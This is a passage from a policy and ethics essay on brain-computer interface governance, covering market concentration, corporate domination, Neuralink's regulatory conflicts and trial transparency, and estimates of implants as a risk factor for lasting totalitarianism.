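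### Nadler's case for small firms

The legal researcher Roland Nadler (2023), in *Antitrust as a Guardrail for Socially Responsible Neurotechnology Design*, argues that companies have no rightful authority over the most contested choices about what a brain device permits. He begins with internet platforms, whose owners decide what people may post and, less visibly, influence public discussion by arranging what people find. Their automated tools can reproduce prejudice, as when autocomplete repeated racial stereotypes. Users have little choice because a few services dominate and mostly don't work with competing ones. Owners who decline to make rules still exercise authority, since leaving dangerous posts up is also a decision.

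Nadler expects BCIs that can stimulate the brain to follow a similar course unless society steers them elsewhere. They would spread beyond medicine, become ordinary tools for communication and social life, and come from a few large firms. He uses three hypothetical cases to show what those firms would have to decide.

In one of Nadler's scenarios, a stimulator has successfully treated a young adult's severe anxiety. The former patient is now questioning their sexual orientation and tries to quiet those thoughts with the device, but its software keeps redirecting the stimulation. They ask the chief product designer to change the algorithm. The company could allow this use or release an update that makes it impossible. Nadler asks whether it matters if local law bans conversion therapy, or if the person is a minor.

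Another company is building a speech BCI and must decide whether its language software should classify some utterances as hate speech. If so, someone has to define hate speech, check that the software identifies it correctly, and decide what the device does when a user says something that meets the definition.

In the last case, activists plan to occupy a government building peacefully to protest a new law. They rehearse in a simulation of the building, using wearable stimulators. The manufacturer could build in surveillance to detect unlawful plans, and would then have to decide whether to act on what it found. Nadler asks whether the answer changes if the new law violates fundamental human rights.

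Nadler deliberately leaves all three questions unanswered. Because reasonable people will disagree about them, he thinks the democratic public should decide, rather than the engineers and executives who happen to run the company. The engineers and executives would still carry out the decisions, but they would answer to users, others affected and society as a whole. He believes holding them accountable gets harder as a firm grows, so he wants many small firms instead of one or two dominant ones, with merger law as one possible way to achieve this.

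Nadler is careful about how much he claims. He calls the comparison with the internet a loose analogy, offers no economic data, and says the future he describes is not inevitable. He also rejects the idea that platforms should stop moderating hateful or false content.

### Four conditions, applied to a speech implant

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) examines AI companies and human rights in the EU. Marciniak sees the greatest danger to rights where a service is important to social or economic life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to get them reviewed. He gives less weight to a company's size, which he does not regard as wrongful in itself.

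| Condition | Participant in a speech-implant trial today | Customer of a future speech implant |
|---|---|---|
| Important service | Yes, for someone with no other quick way to speak | Yes, for the same reason |
| Provider hard to replace | Yes, since another implant means another operation | Yes, unless other firms' software works with the implant |
| Opaque decisions | Partly: researchers can explain the system, but the language model is hard to inspect | Probably, unless the maker has to disclose filters and settings |
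| No effective review | Partly: an ethics committee oversees the trial | Probably, since no existing body specializes in such appeals |

The first condition applies strongly to Casey Harrell. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) reports that he can move almost no part of his body. *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again as Daughter Rediscovers the Voice* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that he could use his implant at home without researchers operating it. A meditation headband meets neither of the first two conditions, because its owner can take it off and buy another. A contract clause that is a minor nuisance to the headband's owner can therefore be a serious threat to someone in Harrell's position.

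The test is useful because it suggests remedies that don't require changing the company's size. Letting another firm supply the decoder would weaken the second condition, and an appeals body would remove the fourth. The test is less useful when only some of the conditions hold, because Marciniak does not rank them. For example, a maker that openly announced its implant would never voice a swear word would be transparent about its decision but would still prevent the user from swearing.

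### Why a kind company can still be objectionable

*Domination and Subordination*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), restates a theory of freedom that he traces to ancient Rome. In this theory, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, whether or not that power is used. Pettit's example is a worker whose employer could fire them for speaking out at election time but chooses not to, so the worker speaks freely only with the employer's permission.

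A speech filter prevents users from saying certain things, and a threat of suspension penalizes them for saying those things. On Pettit's account, a company that can do either at will dominates its users, even if it never blocks their speech.

Some of these powers matter more than others. Pettit is most concerned with "basic liberties", the choices people need to flourish in their society, which include communicating with others. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A company that can change only the colour of a cursor gives users no reason for fear. But a user may have to rely on an implant maker's decoder to criticize that maker in public, and could reasonably hesitate to do so.

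In IAI's *The Big Brotherhood of Digital Giants Is Taking Away Our Freedom*, Pettit illustrates the point with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Torvald dotes on Nora and lets her do as she likes, but the law gives him the power to stop her. Pettit concludes that she is not free, and that users of Google and Facebook are in a similar position because those companies could expose or penalize them. The argument has practical importance for implants because a user may depend on one for ten years. In that time the company could be sold, change its management or run short of money, and new owners would have the same power over the user but not necessarily the same goodwill.

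In her 2015 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson described a similar power, that of employers over workers, as "private government". People live under it when someone can give them orders in some part of their lives, punish disobedience, and treat the reasons as none of their business. She argued that most Americans work under something like a dictatorship that can change its orders without notice, search its subjects and punish them for their politics.

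Anderson's account fits Esser's suspension well, since a company issued a rule, punished her for breaking it and did not properly explain why. It fits technical limits less well, because a user whose decoder cannot produce a word has not been given an order to disobey. Pettit's definition does cover this case.

Pettit's paper replies to Niko Kolodny, who thinks people should object mainly to subordination, or ranking below someone else. For Kolodny, only individual human beings can subordinate or be subordinated, so a company could not subordinate its users, though its owner perhaps could. Pettit's theory applies better to implant makers because he thinks an organization can dominate people.

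One objection is that someone who could not speak before the implant has gained far more freedom than they have lost. Anderson distinguishes negative freedom, the absence of interference, from positive freedom, having many options within reach, and republican freedom, the absence of domination. She values all three and accepts trade-offs between them. *Digital Domination* (2025) likewise argues that AI may give people more free time while violating republican liberty. A speech implant can greatly increase a person's positive freedom even if its maker dominates them, so domination is a poor reason to refuse the implant but a good reason to limit the maker's power, provided the limits do not make the implant unavailable.

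Removing that power altogether would not be sensible, because Neuralink could not have restored Noland Arbaugh's control of his cursor without it. Pettit objects to unchecked power, so his objection is met if the company is accountable to someone for how it uses its access.

### Would small firms answer to the public?

Nadler's conclusion does not follow easily from his principle. If the public should decide whether a stimulator may suppress sexual feelings, letting fifty small companies each decide is no more democratic than letting one large company decide. Users would have more choice, but the public still would not make the decision.

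Pettit and Anderson both doubt that choice is enough. Pettit argues that moving between technology companies is like Ibsen's Nora leaving Torvald for another husband with the same legal powers. Anderson says that nineteenth-century defenders of the free market in effect told workers to "choose your Leviathan". She concedes that competition would put some pressure on bad rulers to soften, but denies that consenting to one option can justify a set of options that are all bad.

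Pettit's version goes too far for implants because he assumes that no company will give up its power over users, since advertisers pay for that power. Insurers and health services may pay for implants, so a maker could afford to let users control their own filters, and might attract patients by doing so. If users held the software keys to those settings, choosing that maker would free them from this form of domination.

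The record of small firms is not encouraging, though. Most of the headset companies that the Neurorights Foundation studied did not answer its letters. ElevenLabs, founded in 2022, was far smaller than Google when it cut off Esser's voice. Small companies attract less attention from journalists and regulators, and lawmakers often excuse them from duties that cost money. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to run a complaints system and take part in outside dispute settlement, but exempts most firms with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of up to €10 million.

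Competition may also reward the wrong settings. If one maker blocked the use in Nadler's first case, a rival could win customers by allowing it, or by offering stronger stimulation to people who enjoy it. An employer or care home buying devices for other people might prefer the one that gives it the most control over the wearer.

One clear advantage of a small firm is that its bad decisions affect fewer people. Nadler claims only that a small firm's course would be easier to correct.

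He also says little about medical regulators, who already constrain these companies. The maker of a high-risk implant generally needs FDA approval for changes that affect safety or effectiveness, so it could not lawfully raise every user's stimulation limit overnight. ASU College of Global Futures' *The ethics of advanced brain machine interfaces*, which reproduces remarks to a US National Academies committee in 2020, asks who would oversee enhancement devices sold without medical claims. The FDA would probably still oversee implants, because US law treats a product intended to affect the structure or function of the body as a medical device. It does not review most low-risk wellness headsets.

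The FDA judges whether a device is safe and works, which does not settle whether a hate-speech filter is fair. Updates are also hard to regulate. *From Neurons to Conversation* describes an unresolved problem in fitting a decoder that keeps learning within rules that require control over every change. The review suggests that makers may have to rely for now on locked versions and cautious updates, which would also help users know when the device's own rules had changed.

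### Representation, appeal and public rules

Anderson considers four ways to protect people under any government: the freedom to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights, and a voice in decisions. She concludes that nothing can adequately replace a voice for workers. She cites Germany, where employees of large companies elect members of the supervisory board, and a survey in which 85 percent of American workers wanted management and workers to run firms jointly.

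Implant users could also have board seats. US law already requires patients to hold a majority of board seats at most federally funded community health centres. User directors would see problems that executives miss, such as how it feels when a decoder replaces a joke with a politer sentence. They would also learn about planned changes in advance, when objecting is most useful.

A few board seats would not give users much power if the other directors could outvote them. LPE Project's *Worker Voice Worker Power* makes a related criticism of Anderson, arguing that workers facing a hostile employer need legal protection, rights and the ability to leave before they can have an effective voice. Implant users have even less leverage, because a director who depends on the company to be able to speak has a strong reason not to offend it. Many people with ALS would not live to finish a long term.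 Users also could not represent everyone with a stake in Nadler's cases, such as the targets of hate speech. Patient organizations could fill some seats, which would solve the problem of unfinished terms and make directors less dependent on the company.

An independent appeal would help individuals sooner. Marciniak recommends giving anyone materially affected by a decision made with AI an identifiable human decision-maker, understandable reasons, access to the evidence and an effective way to appeal. Esser had to appeal to the company that had banned her. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial model because it can overrule the company on individual posts, but it hears only a tiny share of the appeals it receives and often takes weeks. Someone who has lost their voice cannot wait that long, so the implant should keep working normally during an appeal unless it is physically dangerous.

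Appeals are also limited, because if the company writes the rules, the appeals body may only be able to confirm that the company applied a bad rule correctly. Public rules would give the body a different standard to apply, and they are the only remedy here that directly meets Nadler's demand for public authority. They are also the most dangerous remedy if a government misuses them. A state that punishes homosexuality could order makers to allow, or even require, the stimulation in Nadler's first case. Majorities should therefore not decide everything, and the legal protection of freedom of thought is one reason they cannot lawfully do so.

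For ordinary conversation, the best rule would forbid makers from filtering a user's words without the user's consent. People who speak with their mouths face no such filter, although they may be taken to court for threats or harassment. Someone who speaks through an implant should have the same freedom and liability. A platform could still moderate what that person posts on it. This rule would settle most of Nadler's second case without anyone having to define hate speech for a device.

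Stimulation needs more detailed rules because the device itself can cause harm. Legislators could ban particular uses on children, regulators could set outer limits for safety, and doctors could adjust settings for each patient within those limits. Surveillance of users' plans, as in the protest case, should be banned as a default feature. These rules would bind small and large makers alike, so they would be useful even if the market never became as fragmented as Nadler hopes.

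## Influence over regulators, elections and public information

Public rules for brain devices would do little good if the richest company could choose who wrote and enforced them. A wealthy owner can gain that kind of influence by funding election campaigns, hiring lobbyists or former regulators, taking a government post, or buying a platform where people get their news. A company that runs its own trials also controls much of the evidence that regulators and the public need to judge its product.

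Musk and Neuralink have done most of these things, which gave them the means to sway decisions but doesn't prove that they did. A conflict of interest exists whenever someone's private stake could affect how they carry out a public duty, even if it never does. Showing influence requires evidence that private pressure changed a decision. The record on Musk and Neuralink contains many conflicts of interest but very little evidence of such influence.

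### From campaign money to a government post

Musk spent more than $250 million to help re-elect Donald Trump in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *FDA staff reviewing Elon Musk's Neuralink were included in employee firings*. Federal filings show he spent about $290 million in total on that year's elections, including congressional races, which is nearly a quarter of all the money Neuralink has raised.

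Nobody can show that Musk's 2024 spending decided the election, and money does not reliably win votes. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on Wisconsin's April 2025 Supreme Court race, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points. His 2024 spending more clearly brought him close to the winner, Donald Trump. In January 2025 Trump launched the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort that Musk led until the end of May. Its targets included agencies that regulate his companies.

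### The FDA firings and what followed

Over the weekend of 15 February 2025, the FDA dismissed about 20 people from its office of neurological and physical medicine devices, including several who worked on Neuralink. The office reviews applications for human trials from Neuralink and other implant makers. Two sources told Reuters that the dismissal letters cited poor performance, although the employees had received top ratings weeks earlier and nobody had consulted their supervisors. The agency also fired Ross Segan, a senior official who oversaw a team reviewing Neuralink's devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Official With Oversight of Musk’s Neuralink Devices Fired* (2025).

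The conflict of interest is glaring, but the evidence does not suggest that the reviewers were targeted because of Neuralink. Both of Reuters' sources doubted it. The cuts fell on probationary staff, who have fewer legal protections, and also removed people reviewing other companies' implants (Cameron, 2025, *FDA staff reviewing Neuralink fired by Elon Musk-led DOGE*). Losing reviewers was likely to slow Neuralink's own applications too. The White House said the administration would "abide by ethics laws", and Trump had said Musk would excuse himself from conflicts. Musk and the FDA did not respond to Reuters.

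Firings at a regulator can influence its decisions even if nobody intended that. Victor Krauthamer, a former FDA official who once ran the office that reviews human trials of brain implants, called the dismissals intimidating to the staff overseeing Neuralink's trial. A reviewer who has just seen colleagues fired in cuts led by Musk, Neuralink's owner, has a reason to hesitate before refusing a company request. In Pettit's terms, that reviewer is exposed to unchecked power even if Musk has never thought about the office.

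A week later, the FDA began asking dismissed staff to return. One reviewer said that many or most of the dismissed device reviewers had been asked back, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA rehires some laid-off staff, though some fear lasting damage to trust* (2025). The agency was trying to rehire around 300 employees and had reportedly already rehired the scientists reviewing Neuralink, according to The Independent's *Scientists reviewing Musk’s Neuralink are fired* (2025).

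Business pressure may well have caused the reversal. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, had written to the health department asking for it. Company user fees fund many FDA reviewers, and the recalled reviewer told Al-Faruque that most of those returning were in this group. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, also suspected pressure from industry, along with patient groups and experienced Republicans, though both he and the reviewer were guessing. Still, this is the best evidence of corporate influence in the episode, and the companies wanted more regulators, because they cannot sell high-risk devices until the FDA has reviewed them.

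No public evidence shows that the FDA has been easier on Neuralink since Musk took a government post. The agency rejected the company's first application for human trials in 2022 and allowed the trials only after Neuralink had addressed its safety concerns. It gave Neuralink's Blindsight implant a designation meant to speed up review in 2024, before Musk had the post. Comparing the FDA's treatment of Neuralink with its treatment of rivals would be the best test, but the agency keeps most of those files confidential.

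### Why recusal would not have been enough

US law makes it a crime for officials to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects their financial interests. The law covered Musk, who was a temporary "special government employee". A decision on Neuralink's trial would clearly be a particular matter. A decision to dismiss thousands of probationary workers probably would not, because it does not single out a company or an industry. Musk could therefore have kept the exact terms of Trump's promise while cutting staff at the office that reviews Neuralink's implants.

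A better rule would bar anyone from influencing the staff or budget of an agency that regulates their company. It should also require financial disclosures to be public, since the White House let Musk file his confidentially.

Divestment, or selling the stake, removes the financial motive altogether. Henry Paulson sold nearly $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares when he became US Treasury secretary in 2006. Musk would almost certainly have turned down a government post that required divestment, because he would have had to give up control of Tesla and SpaceX as well as Neuralink. His refusal would have been an acceptable loss for a job with power over his own regulators. Neither remedy would have affected his campaign spending.

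### Hiring the regulator

In December 2025 Neuralink hired David McMullen to lead its medical affairs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Neuralink Hires FDA Brain Chip Regulator to Lead Medical Affairs* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink hires FDA executive* reports that he had run the FDA's neurological devices office since 2022 and had previously spent nearly six years at the National Institutes of Health. He said his "highest calling" had always been to get safe and effective devices to the people who needed them most. Neuralink and the FDA did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions.

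Infinity Compliance's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink taps FDA regulator who led division overseeing the startup*, a reposted news report, adds that McMullen once worked in a Duke University laboratory with researchers who later became senior at Neuralink. It also says his appointment casts doubt on the administration's promise to stop regulators from moving into industry. His ties to these researchers and his move to Neuralink are grounds for suspicion, but nothing published shows that he favoured the company while at the FDA.

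Neuralink's rivals hire former regulators too. Precision Neuroscience (2025) announced in June that Vivek Pinto, a former division director at the FDA's device centre, would become its director of medical affairs. Because the field is so small, few people outside the FDA know what evidence it will accept. A company that employs one of them is less likely to put patients through a badly designed trial.

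Concern is still justified for two reasons. Officials who hope for a job in industry may treat a likely employer leniently long before they apply. The head of that office can also see every company's confidential applications. Federal law protects trade secrets, but a former director will still remember which of a rival's designs ran into trouble.

The existing limits on officials who take jobs with companies they regulated are narrow. Officials must stop working on a company's business once they start discussing a job with it. After leaving, they may never represent the company to the government on a specific application they handled personally. For two years, they also may not represent it on applications that were pending under them in their last year. They can generally still advise the company behind the scenes.

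A much stronger rule would ban officials for two years from joining any company whose applications they had supervised. It would have kept McMullen from joining Neuralink until December 2027, more than a year after the FDA permitted the pivotal trial. It would also make the FDA less attractive to specialists it already struggles to keep. Allison Komiyama, a regulatory consultant, said that some of the reviewers dismissed in February 2025 already had industry interviews lined up when the agency asked them back. Limiting the ban to directors, and paying them while they wait, would deter fewer specialists.

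### Science by press release

Musk announced Neuralink's first human implant in a two-sentence post on X, which he had bought for $44 billion in 2022, when it was still called Twitter. He also controls how widely posts are shown there. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had changed the system to promote his posts after one about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. *Research participants as 'pioneers'*, a 2026 paper on how neurotechnology researchers talk about their volunteers, reports that Neuralink's own video of Noland Arbaugh playing chess had 96.8 million views.

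Arthur Caplan and Jonathan Moreno called this "science by press release" in their essay for The Hastings Center. They objected that the only source of information about the experiment was the person paying for it, who had a huge financial stake in it. The neurosurgeon Sameer Sheth told *Nature* that Neuralink was sharing only "the bits that they want us to know about", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led Neuralink Faces Expert Scrutiny Over Transparency In Brain Implant Trials*. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and the neurologist Andrew Ko said that secrecy denies other researchers information that could help their work, as Fortune (2024) reported.

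A company's announcement can be true and still tell people very little. In January 2026 Neuralink said it had a record of zero serious device-related adverse events, according to Reuters. If each participant has a probability p of such an event, the chance that n participants all avoid one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A record of no serious events in 30 participants is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten, since at a rate of about 9.5 percent there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none. This calculation favors the company, because the newest participants have had little time for anything to go wrong. The company's category of serious events also seems to exclude the slipped threads that took away much of Arbaugh's control for a time. That may be proper, because trials usually reserve "serious" for events such as death, hospital treatment or lasting injury, but few readers of the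 headline would know this.

### What Neuralink has registered and published

In February 2024 critics objected that Neuralink had not registered its trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public database, as *Neuralink raises ethical concerns among scientists* (2024) noted. Caplan and Moreno accepted that the company was within the law, because the FDA does not require companies to report early feasibility studies of devices. According to Quartz, Neuralink voluntarily registered the trial, called PRIME, that May, about four months after Arbaugh's surgery, so this part of the original complaint is out of date. A copy of the entry on Syfrah, a site that republishes trial records, gives a target of 15 participants.

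The company has since registered its trials in Canada and the United Arab Emirates, as Tundra Space's *CAN-PRIME* and *UAE-PRIME* show. It has also registered CONVOY, a three-person study of controlling assistive devices, according to ClinicalTrialsFind's *CONVOY*. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in the UK, publishes a summary of the British trial that describes an implant with 128 threads, twice the number in most accounts of the N1.

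Registration tells outsiders what a company plans to do, but results have been slower to appear. In October 2025 PYMNTS (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Neuralink had sent the *New England Journal of Medicine* a paper on three patients. The paper includes specific safety outcomes and would open the company's trials to outside scrutiny, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*. It does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Peer review can take a long time, and submitting the paper was a real answer to the critics, but most of what the public knows still comes from the company. In October 2026, for instance, Neuralink said it had transferred a decoder from one participant to another with 99 percent of its parameters unchanged, and that it outperformed the second person's existing decoder, according to The News International's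 *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. An independent scientist would want to know how many other pairs of participants the company had tried.

US law will eventually require some trial results to be made public. FDAAA TrialsTracker, a site that monitors compliance with US reporting rules, lists Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, as covered by the law, even though the trial's title calls it an early feasibility study (*NCT07224256*). VOICE began in October 2025, and its results are due by 31 October 2029. Results from Paradromics' speech trial, which started almost four months later, are due by 30 May 2028 (FDAAA TrialsTracker, *NCT07357428*). The deadlines differ because they are counted from when each trial is complete, so results from a longer trial can stay private for longer. A company seeking its first approval for a device can also ask for up to two more years.

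The FDA sees the data before it approves an implant and publishes a summary when it approves one. But people deciding whether to volunteer, and scientists trying to learn from failures elsewhere, are left uninformed. Regulators could require sponsors to register every implant trial before the first operation and to report results every year, including device faults that injured nobody. Tu proposes a small set of common safety data for all implants, with extra items for each design, though this still needs testing across several hospitals.

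Detailed annual reports could identify the participants in a three-person trial, so some results should go to an independent safety board instead of the public. Companies would also resist showing rivals their progress, but they could report safety and performance without revealing how a decoder works. Annual reporting has the fewest drawbacks of all the remedies for influence over public information, and it is the most specific to implants.

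### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies and their investors now spend far more on politics than any implant maker. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state.

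| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024 elections | about $290 million |
| Leading the Future | Raised in 2025, mainly for the 2026 elections | $125 million |
| Meta | Federal lobbying in 2025 | about $26 million |
| Anthropic | Gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards | $20 million |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying in 2025 | about $3 million |

The figures measure different things, and they predate most of the spending on the November 2026 elections. Meta also lobbies on many issues besides AI. Even so, the amounts given for elections are far larger than what OpenAI spent on lobbying, which suggests that lobbying reports leave out most of the industry's political spending.

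In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects this influence to grow. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI. He argues that companies tend to select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain from it personally, so they will lobby against restraint even if the wider risks are serious. He adds that companies could use their own models to persuade the public, but his one example, an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics, is thin support for a trend. He considers company influence reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model, which he thinks is almost impossible to undo.

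With Anthropic's gift, AI companies are now funding both sides of the argument over regulation, which makes it harder for one company to get its way unopposed. AI companies could also end up funding all the most prominent voices that voters hear, with nobody funding proposals that every company dislikes.

Compulsory disclosure is the usual remedy, and much of it already exists. Super PACs, the US committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, must name their donors, which is how the public knows what Musk spent. But the names can come out after the vote. Voters learned only a month after the 2024 election that Musk had given $20.5 million to RBG PAC, a group that defended Trump's record on abortion. Some non-profit groups can also spend on politics without naming their donors. Congress could close both gaps, but disclosure would not have stopped Musk, who did most of his spending openly.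 Limits on the amounts might have stopped him, but the Supreme Court has barred limits on independent spending by individuals since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. It extended that protection to companies and unions in *Citizens United* in 2010.

### Power from wealth made elsewhere

Very little of Musk's political power comes from neurotechnology. His fortune rests mainly on Tesla and SpaceX, and Neuralink had no product to sell when he spent money on the 2024 campaign. Bezos and Altman also became rich and influential before they backed implant makers. So far, money and fame from other industries have given an implant company an unusual position, the reverse of the sequence in the Norwegian editorial. Neurotechnology law cannot do much about that, but campaign finance and government ethics rules could, and they would apply equally to people who made their fortunes in any other industry.

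Control over trial results, by contrast, comes from running the trials, so a far poorer company would have it too. Implant makers themselves can also hire senior regulators, as Precision did when it appointed Pinto.

Neurotechnology companies could gain political power if implants earned large profits and thousands of people depended on them. Barnett argues that governments will find AI harder to restrain once society relies on it, and the same is true of implants on a smaller scale. A company facing a penalty could warn its users that their updates were at risk, and they would have good reason to lobby for it. Regulators could act against the company more freely if an independent trustee already held enough money to keep the implants working.

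## Could brain implants help make tyranny permanent?

A government that can give orders to an implant maker gains whatever power the maker has over its users. Courts and elections limit what a democratic government may order, but a dictatorship has no such limits. Some writers fear that implants could let a dictatorship suppress opposition so completely that it would never fall. Rafferty (2020) states this fear most fully in *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Futures Studies* (Rafferty, 2021).

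### From hidden dissent to lasting rule

Totalitarian governments try to control every part of their subjects' lives, but they are vulnerable to people who hide their opposition. Cameras and informers can track what people do and say, but a cautious official who has stopped believing in the party may reveal nothing until a coup is under way. Rafferty argues that advanced brain-reading devices would expose such people by showing a regime what emotions they felt when they thought about the state or its leader.

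Devices that write to the brain could go further by causing pain or fear whenever someone had a disloyal thought, or by dampening anger and stimulating affection so that the thought never formed. Police could put an implant in a captured rebel, who would then willingly lead them to other rebels. If nearly everyone had an implant, the regime would have little to fear from its own people, and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Ordinary dictators would also have a reason to become totalitarian, since total control would be easy and would help them survive.

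Rafferty then draws a conclusion about the whole world. Today, democracies sometimes collapse into dictatorship and dictatorships sometimes become democracies. If implants stopped only the second kind of change, free countries would fall one by one and never recover. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a free country has a chance f of falling in any decade, and a dictatorship has a chance r of becoming free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free settles at:

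r / (f + r)

If, to use invented figures, 5 percent of free countries became tyrannies each decade and 10 percent of tyrannies became free, two-thirds of countries would be free in the long run. If implants stopped tyrannies from ever becoming free, the share of free countries would eventually fall to zero, but about 60 percent of the countries that were free at the start would still be free after a century.

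One reader of the forum post replied that free societies could use the same technology to protect themselves. For instance, soldiers could swear to defend the constitution and take a brain scan to confirm that they meant it. In the model, if r fell to 1 percent and f to 0.5 percent, two-thirds of countries would still be free. The gloomy conclusion therefore depends on implants helping dictators much more than democracies. That is plausible, because a dictator can force people to have implants, but the claim needs support.

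The economist Bryan Caplan (not the bioethicist Arthur Caplan) had made part of this case earlier. In a post for Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. Germany's ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He concluded that the most dangerous technology would be anything that solved the problem of succession. According to Rafferty, Caplan's book chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) also said that brain scanning could help dictatorships last. The chapter mentioned scanning only briefly, as a means of surveillance. Rafferty added brain stimulation, the prospect of everyone having a device all the time, and the claim that a single country could then stay totalitarian without a world government.

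### Why a lasting tyranny counts as an existential risk

Existential risks include human extinction and anything else that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how tyranny could do this. Ord calls a world locked into misery by an all-powerful state an "enforced dystopia". Such a world would be an existential catastrophe if entering it closed off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it didn't last for millions of years. A regime that ruled until some outside disaster wiped everyone out would qualify, but one that collapsed after 500 years and left people free to rebuild would instead be a dark age, however terrible for those who lived through it.

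Rafferty claims that implants are an existential risk factor, meaning that they would make a catastrophe of this kind more likely but would not be one themselves.

### What the company contributes

In this argument, a company could help sustain tyranny without wanting to. Firms collect brain recordings to improve their decoders, and Rafferty warns that an authoritarian state could have them sent directly to its archives. If the device can also stimulate the brain, the state could order the company to send out an update, so control of the software keys matters as much as control of the data.

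*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) warns that if one company or state controlled the AI model, the data and the implant, outsiders would find it almost impossible to audit them. It also describes a "totalitarian feedback loop", in which an AI system influences what people perceive and uses data on their compliance to influence them more effectively.

Competition between implant makers offers little protection against tyranny, because a government can give the same order to ten companies as easily as to one. Suppliers based in several countries might be safer, but many governments will prefer domestic makers because they will not want a foreign company to have access to their citizens' brains. Neuralink could therefore refuse to help a foreign dictator without making much difference. Its influence abroad would come mostly from demonstrating a working design that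 others could copy. Its choices would matter much more at home if American democracy failed, because the devices and archives would already exist.

### The estimates

The 2020 forum post multiplied five probabilities to estimate the risk over the next hundred years. The journal version left them out. Rafferty offered a cautious set of figures and a less cautious one:

| Step | Cautious | Less cautious |
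|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently advanced BCIs are developed and become popular | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their people | 30% | 70% |
| This kind of rule spreads to all the major powers | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts until humanity ends | 90% | 95% |
| **All five** | **0.85%** | **5.4%** |

The post rounded the cautious result up to 1 percent, about ten times the risk that Ord assigns to nuclear war.

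The estimate multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so halving any one of them halves the result. Several of the supposedly cautious figures could reasonably be much lower. The 70 percent figure, for example, relies on a survey in which AI researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2100, and on Rafferty's assumption that the necessary BCIs would be easier to build than human-level AI. AI has since advanced far faster than implants, so that assumption now looks wrong.

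| Change to the cautious figures | Result |
|---|---|
| Development at 10% instead of 70% | 0.12% |
| Global spread at 1% instead of 5% | 0.17% |
| Lasting until humanity ends at 10% instead of 90% | 0.09% |
| All three changes | 0.003%, or about 1 in 37,000 |

The post's estimates could also be too low. One reader thought global spread was more likely than 5 percent, because a totalitarian state would not have to conquer anyone if its economy outgrew the rest of the world's.

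Other estimates vary just as widely. Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Yet in a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book containing his chapter that gave him pause. *Stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, puts the risk from all causes below 1 percent over roughly the next century. According to the researcher David Althaus, Clare puts the chance of a regime that controls the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks the danger is considerably greater, but he counts any regime that controls a significant part of humanity's future.

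Rafferty's cautious result is more than 250 times Clare's figure, although it covers only one route to such a regime. Rafferty was highly confident that the estimate was right to within a factor of 100, and accepted that if the error were larger, it would be reasonable to prioritize other risks. Anyone who finds Clare's figure more believable can therefore prioritize other risks by Rafferty's own standard. All of these numbers rest on little evidence, and they are more useful for finding which step people disagree about than for ranking dangers.

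### How much risk the technology adds

A risk factor should be measured by how much it changes the chance of catastrophe:

added risk = P(lasting tyranny with the technology) − P(lasting tyranny without it)

In an invented example, nearly everyone has an advanced implant in each of 10,000 possible futures. Lasting tyranny arises in 80 of them, and in 70 of those the regime uses implants to keep control. Without implants, 50 of the same 10,000 futures end in lasting tyranny through cameras, informers and armed force. Implants therefore add 30 cases, or 0.3 percentage points. The other 40 regimes that used implants would have lasted without them.

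If the chance of implants becoming that common is 20 percent, their overall contribution today is a fifth of 0.3, or 0.06 percentage points.

Rafferty did not make this subtraction in the forum post. Rafferty spread Caplan's 5 percent evenly over ten centuries to get 0.5 percent per century, compared that with the post's own result and concluded that BCIs would almost double the risk. But the post's result covers only tyranny that relies on implants, including cases that would have happened without them. Caplan's figure is also a poor baseline for a world without the technology, since his chapter had already considered brain scanning. And he was estimating the risk of a regime that lasts a thousand years, whereas Rafferty was estimating the risk of one that lasts until humanity ends.

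### Could a device find or stop a dissident?

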